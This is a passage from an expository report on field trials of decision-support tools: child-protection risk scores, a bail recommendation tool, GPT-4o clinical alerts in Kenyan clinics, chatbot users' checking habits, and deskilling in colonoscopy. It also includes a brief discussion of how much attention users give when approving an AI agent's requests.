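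4. **Measure discrimination.** Add closed cases with known outcomes, some with right advice and some with wrong advice. Calculate how often staff yield to the right advice and resist the wrong advice, and see whether the two rates add up to clearly more than 100%.
5. **Read the results together.** A low rate of changed answers means little if most cases never reach a person, and a high one may be a good sign if the changes are improvements.

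The last step is a matter of judgement, but some patterns are fairly clear:

| What the audit finds | Who is deciding |
|---|---|
| Few changed answers, and staff resist planted errors | The staff, with little help from the tool |
| Many changed answers, most of them also without the advice, and staff resist planted errors | The staff, with useful evidence from the tool |
| Many changed answers, and staff yield equally to right and wrong advice | The tool, in the cases where it disagrees with staff |
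| Staff judge well, but the default settles many cases | Whoever set the default, in those cases |
| Staff follow a threshold that nobody in the office chose | The supplier, in cases near the threshold |

Several of these can be true of one office. The southern staff might judge evidence well on the 600 claims they open, while the other 400 get the default decision. In that case the office needs to change the default or hire enough people to open the remaining claims, rather than retrain its staff or remove the tool's advice.

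## What happens in workplaces and over months of use

Researchers can learn how staff treat a tool by planting errors, but they have to follow real cases to learn whether claimants or patients end up better off because of it. They have done so in child-protection agencies, a courthouse and a chain of clinics, where people have little time for each case and are held accountable for their mistakes.

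### A risk score for child-protection teams

In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to review new reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. They have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to each family, and they send one in about 30% of cases. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether a risk score would help the teams choose.

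For a random set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 showing how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. A model calculated the score mainly from the household's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. The score came with no recommendation on whether to investigate, and workers didn't have to consult it. They wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

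The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills used hospital records to see what happened to them afterwards:

| Outcome | Change with access to the score | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on that index | −60% | 0.004 |

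The teams achieved this by choosing better which children to investigate, not by investigating more families or picking the children with the highest scores. They investigated about the same share of children at every score, with or without the tool. When the team had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when it didn't. The children whom teams didn't investigate also came to less harm when the team had the score, although that difference was only marginally significant.

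Workers could do this because they had information the model lacked. State law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and so gets a low score. A long history produces a high score, even if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. When teams had the score, workers more often mentioned in their notes what was new or urgent and what had happened before (up 4.3 percentage points), and they wrote more about siblings and custody. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. If so, the score helped in the way a good layout is meant to. They admit that seeing any number might have had some of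 the same effect, by reminding the team to think about history.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The January 2025 version of Grimon and Mills put the fall in injuries at 29%. An earlier draft also reported that teams with the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That result disappeared once the researchers excluded 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the tool. The trial detected no effect on later reports or on foster-care placements. Grimon and Mills also conclude that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, which would be complementarity, but they calculated this rather than testing it, because the law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided.

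Without the score, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. Most of that gap closed when the score was available. These results are uncertain because the sample had only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

Workers in another trial followed the score more closely. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026) gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score alongside the usual records, in a trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than hospital records would be. Grimon and Mills warn that the number of reports depends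 partly on who sees the child, and different people see a child in foster care.

Workers also don't seem to follow such scores blindly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a similar tool in Allegheny County, where guidelines strongly encouraged staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases. Staff followed the tool less often when a technical fault had made the score wrong. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the underlying records. Green mentions these workers as an exception to his criticism of human oversight.

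### A bail recommendation for a judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or to demand cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied a tool that does give a verdict. It uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw it in a random selection of hearings:

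| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended release, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |

The judge would have agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing it, and seeing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points. Even after seeing it, the judge went against it in nearly a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient.

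Judging whether the decisions improved is harder, because nobody can observe what a person who got cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment gets around it. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the judge releases 750 of each. (The figures are illustrative.) With the recommendation, 620 of those released stay out of trouble and 130 don't. Without it, 610 do and 140 don't. Let *N* be the unknown number in each group who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Because a random draw formed the groups, *N* is the same in both, apart from chance. The judge's errors are the people released who offended, plus the people given cash bail who wouldn't have:

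- with the recommendation, 130 + (*N* − 620) = *N* − 490;
- without it, 140 + (*N* − 610) = *N* − 470.

Subtracting one total from the other cancels *N*, so we can tell that the recommendation prevented 20 errors without knowing how many there were in total.

In the real data, the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool deciding alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who didn't need it. A language model also did worse than the judge.

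This result is only partial evidence against the view that formulas beat experts. The formula's recommendation combines a forecast with the county's resources and tolerance for risk. The error rate gives an unnecessary demand for bail the same weight as a violent crime, and a county that disagrees might prefer the harsher tool. The analysis also used interim data and, as Grimon and Mills point out, the trial involved only one judge. Still, the wider evidence is similar. *Man and machine* concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

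### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes as she writes them. A green tick means the model found no problems, and a yellow bell means there is advice she can open or ignore. She has to acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing, though she can leave her plan as it is. The tool therefore evaluates the clinician's work after she has formed a view, much like the late warning that Miller's framework allows.

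In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Doctors who didn't know which visits had involved AI then rated the records of 5,666 visits. A few days after this study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a second trial in the same network, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It used a stricter test by measuring whether patients' treatment failed within 14 days.

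| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and feedback from March | No added incentives |
| Quality of care in the records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes |
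| Patients with the tool | 3.8% not feeling better | 2.2% treatment failure |
| Patients without it | 4.3% not feeling better | 2.0% treatment failure |

Neither difference in patients' health was statistically significant. The raw figures in the second trial slightly favour the clinicians without AI, but the two groups were split unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline 90 did and 585 did not. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool led to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may therefore have a small benefit, but is unlikely to have a large one.

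The records may have improved much more than patients' outcomes because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway, which left little room for better diagnoses to improve outcomes within two weeks. Clinicians may also have recorded more of their care without changing it. The tool used the notes, as did the doctors who rated the care, so a clinician could satisfy both by writing down a question she had always asked but never recorded. The largest improvement in the first study, a 32% fall in errors, was in taking the patient's history, where better recording would matter most. In the second trial, the researchers found no difference in correct antibiotic use among patients with a fever, although that comparison included only 315 patients.

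Clinicians liked the tool more than these results would suggest. Everyone who answered Korom and colleagues' survey said the tool improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect "substantial". Penda employees worked on both studies, and OpenAI funded the first and helped analyse it.

### Alerts that people leave standing

Clinicians at Penda often did nothing about a red alert. Korom and colleagues counted the visits in which the last alert was still red when the clinician finished. The software also ran for a control group of clinicians, but hid its alerts from them. In the first month, visits ended with a red alert only slightly less often when clinicians could see the alerts.

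Much of the trouble was that warnings came too late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. In early tests, the tool checked the plan only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, and by then the clinician had usually explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Heavy use also slowed the software down. Penda moved the checks earlier, cut the average response to under three seconds, and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. It also showed each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Clinicians then left alerts unresolved substantially less often.

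A clinician ranked this way can get a perfect score by acting on every alert, including the wrong ones, or by rewording her notes until the alert goes away.

Most of the advice seems to have been good. In the second trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Since only 82 alerts were rated neutral or unsafe, at least 150 of the 232 rejections were of advice the panel had rated safe and appropriate. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Some clinicians may have had reasons they didn't write down, but this is mostly under-reliance. The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the model gave a green tick to a serious mistake.

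The same difficulty arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer and may ask the user to approve each action, such as deleting a file. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 500 is harmful. A user who reads each request for 15 seconds spends 50 minutes a day on them and finds a harmful one about every two and a half days. If she judges every request correctly, she approves 99.8% of them, compared with 100% if she approves them all without reading. An approval rate from the developer could therefore hardly show whether she reads the requests, but the time she spends on each one and her response to planted harmful requests could.

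One possible remedy, based on Penda's colours, is to interrupt people only for serious matters. If the agent asked only about the day's ten riskiest actions, the user could spend five minutes on each in the same total time. But she would never see a harmful action that the software had classed as routine.

### Checking when nobody requires it

Most chatbot users get no red alerts and have no supervisor. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how they respond to a chatbot's answers in 98,007 real conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. They used a language model to classify what the user wrote after each answer. When an answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of replies questioned it by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing the answer, while in the rest the user carried on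 without questioning it.

The 71.3% of answers may include some that people looked up elsewhere, and many answers aren't worth checking. Users also varied widely around the average. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers.

Answers that expressed uncertainty had only a 10% higher ratio of checks to acceptances, after adjusting for the topic, the model and other features. For example, if users checked 10 unhedged answers for every 70 they accepted, they would check 11 hedged answers for every 70. Hedging may not have caused this difference, since a difficult question may produce both a hedged answer and a doubtful user. The small difference fits the laboratory evidence that stating uncertainty does little by itself.

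Users often had no source to check an answer against, and those who wanted evidence usually had to ask the system that had made the claim. Almost 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only about 1.5% came with a link or other source that the researchers could find in the released records. The gap is wide even allowing for errors in detecting such appeals.

Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months with the developers of a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Their paper, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, follows three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital who used the model with nine infants and had the expertise and evidence to check its predictions. The hospital allowed the team to show the prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, so they always reached their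 own view first.

At first the tool showed only a number. For the second infant it gave a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked what in the video the estimate was based on. The developers had thought they would have to explain how the model worked. Instead, they added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of the video, so that clinicians could replay the parts that had raised it. With the third infant, the clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds, saw a clenched fist, and decided it was probably a coincidence.

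For the eighth infant, the model put the risk of cerebral palsy at 76%, but the clinicians thought it was low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" one of them said. She watched the video again and assessed the child's movements further, and the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

This is close to what supporters of evidence-only support hope for, even though the tool showed a verdict. The clinicians neither deferred to the verdict nor dismissed it, because they could examine the same video themselves. But nine infants are very few. Clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is one or two years old, so nobody could know at the time whether the second look had helped or had only added to the parents' worry. The clinicians also knew a researcher was watching, and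 with so few cases they had time to replay each video, which they might not do with 40 infants a day.

### Where the laboratory results hold up

The field trials fit the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, where combining people and AI improved performance when the people alone were better than the AI alone. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, which the model lacked, and they improved. The judge in Dane County received a recommendation based on age and criminal history, which probably added little to what the judge already knew.

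But the two cases also differ in other ways. The social workers decided in groups, had a sprawling history to summarise, and saw a score without a recommendation. Any of these could explain their success. Grimon and Mills found larger gains in equity in bigger teams. None of these trials compared a score, a verdict and a list of evidence in the same workplace, so they can't show which works best. Random assignment shows the average effect of access to a tool, but explanations of how that effect came about rest on weaker evidence, such as meeting notes.

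Experiments and field studies differ most clearly on over-reliance. Participants in experiments often followed wrong verdicts, whereas the judge and the Kenyan clinicians more often disregarded the advice, and the clinicians were often wrong to. One reason may be that professionals have to answer for the result, and many have already made a plan. Another may be that advice can add work or remove it. A tired clinician has a motive to ignore a red alert, which means asking another question or changing a prescription, and to accept a "low risk" label, which means less work. None of the field trials tested a tool that let staff skip a step, so their results give little reassurance about tools that do.

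Researchers also can't easily plant errors in field trials, because a wrong score could lead a team to leave a child in danger. They have to wait for errors to occur naturally, like the fault in Allegheny County, or judge the advice afterwards, as the Kenyan panel did. In laboratories, they can control errors exactly, but participants rarely use a tool for more than a few hours.

### Whether people lose skill

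People who use a good tool for months may get worse at doing the work without it, because they get less practice. Wickens and others studied a different problem, the slow reactions people have when automation suddenly fails, which can happen on the first day of use.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined how often endoscopists, who inspect the bowel with a camera, found growths that can become cancer. It compared their detection rates when working without AI, before and after several centres began using AI, and reported a lower rate afterwards. Agweyu and colleagues cite the study in warning that relying on AI could erode clinicians' abilities.

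It was an observational study, so the fall could have another cause. Once a centre has AI, its doctors may use it for some patients and not others, and the patients they examine without it may no longer be typical. The following illustrative figures show how much this could matter:

| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at high risk | 40% | 20% |
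| Growths found in high-risk patients | 45% | 45% |
| Growths found in low-risk patients | 20% | 20% |
| Growths found overall | 30% | 25% |

The overall rate falls by five percentage points even though the doctors are as good as before. Researchers can check for this effect by comparing detection rates within each risk group. If the rate among high-risk patients had fallen from 45% to 35%, a smaller share of such patients couldn't explain it. But this check only accounts for differences in the records. Doctors might also choose AI for patients who worry them for reasons nobody writes down.

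A stronger study would choose at random which patients had AI, so that those examined without it were typical of everyone the centre treats. Researchers would also need to compare similar centres without AI, in case detection was falling everywhere, perhaps because of busier schedules or younger patients. To measure skill more directly, a second doctor could repeat some of the examinations and count the growths the first one missed. This would show whether the first doctor had overlooked growths or there were none to find. Doctors could also review the same recorded examinations with known growths, although this wouldn't test how well they steer the camera.

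Even a real fall in unaided detection might reflect reduced attention rather than lost skill. A doctor used to AI pointing out growths may look less carefully on days when it is off, but recover within a week if it stays off. A doctor who can no longer recognise a flat growth would need retraining. Switching the AI off for a few weeks and tracking the detection rate would help to distinguish the two.

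Some evidence points the other way. Among Penda visits with the tool, the share that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% over the study, and Korom and colleagues believe that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes. This is plausible because each alert came with a reason and a suggested action, which a clinician could apply to the next patient. But part of the fall could also reflect changes to the alert settings, which Penda was still adjusting in the first month, or clinicians learning to write notes that triggered fewer alerts. The study lasted less than three months and did not test the same clinicians after taking the tool away. People can also improve without AI, as the unassisted raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study seem to have done.

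In Colorado, the score's benefit was about the same for children who entered the trial early and those who entered in the middle, although the estimates are imprecise. At the end of the trial, supervisors could still explain that the score summarised a family's history and didn't measure every kind of risk. Workers also kept practising without the score, because the tool didn't show one for control families.

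A hospital could copy that arrangement. If doctors did a random tenth of suitable examinations without AI, they would keep their unaided skills in practice, and the hospital could measure those skills fairly each month. The patients in that tenth would miss any benefit from the AI, so the hospital would have to tell them, and might have a second doctor check the result.
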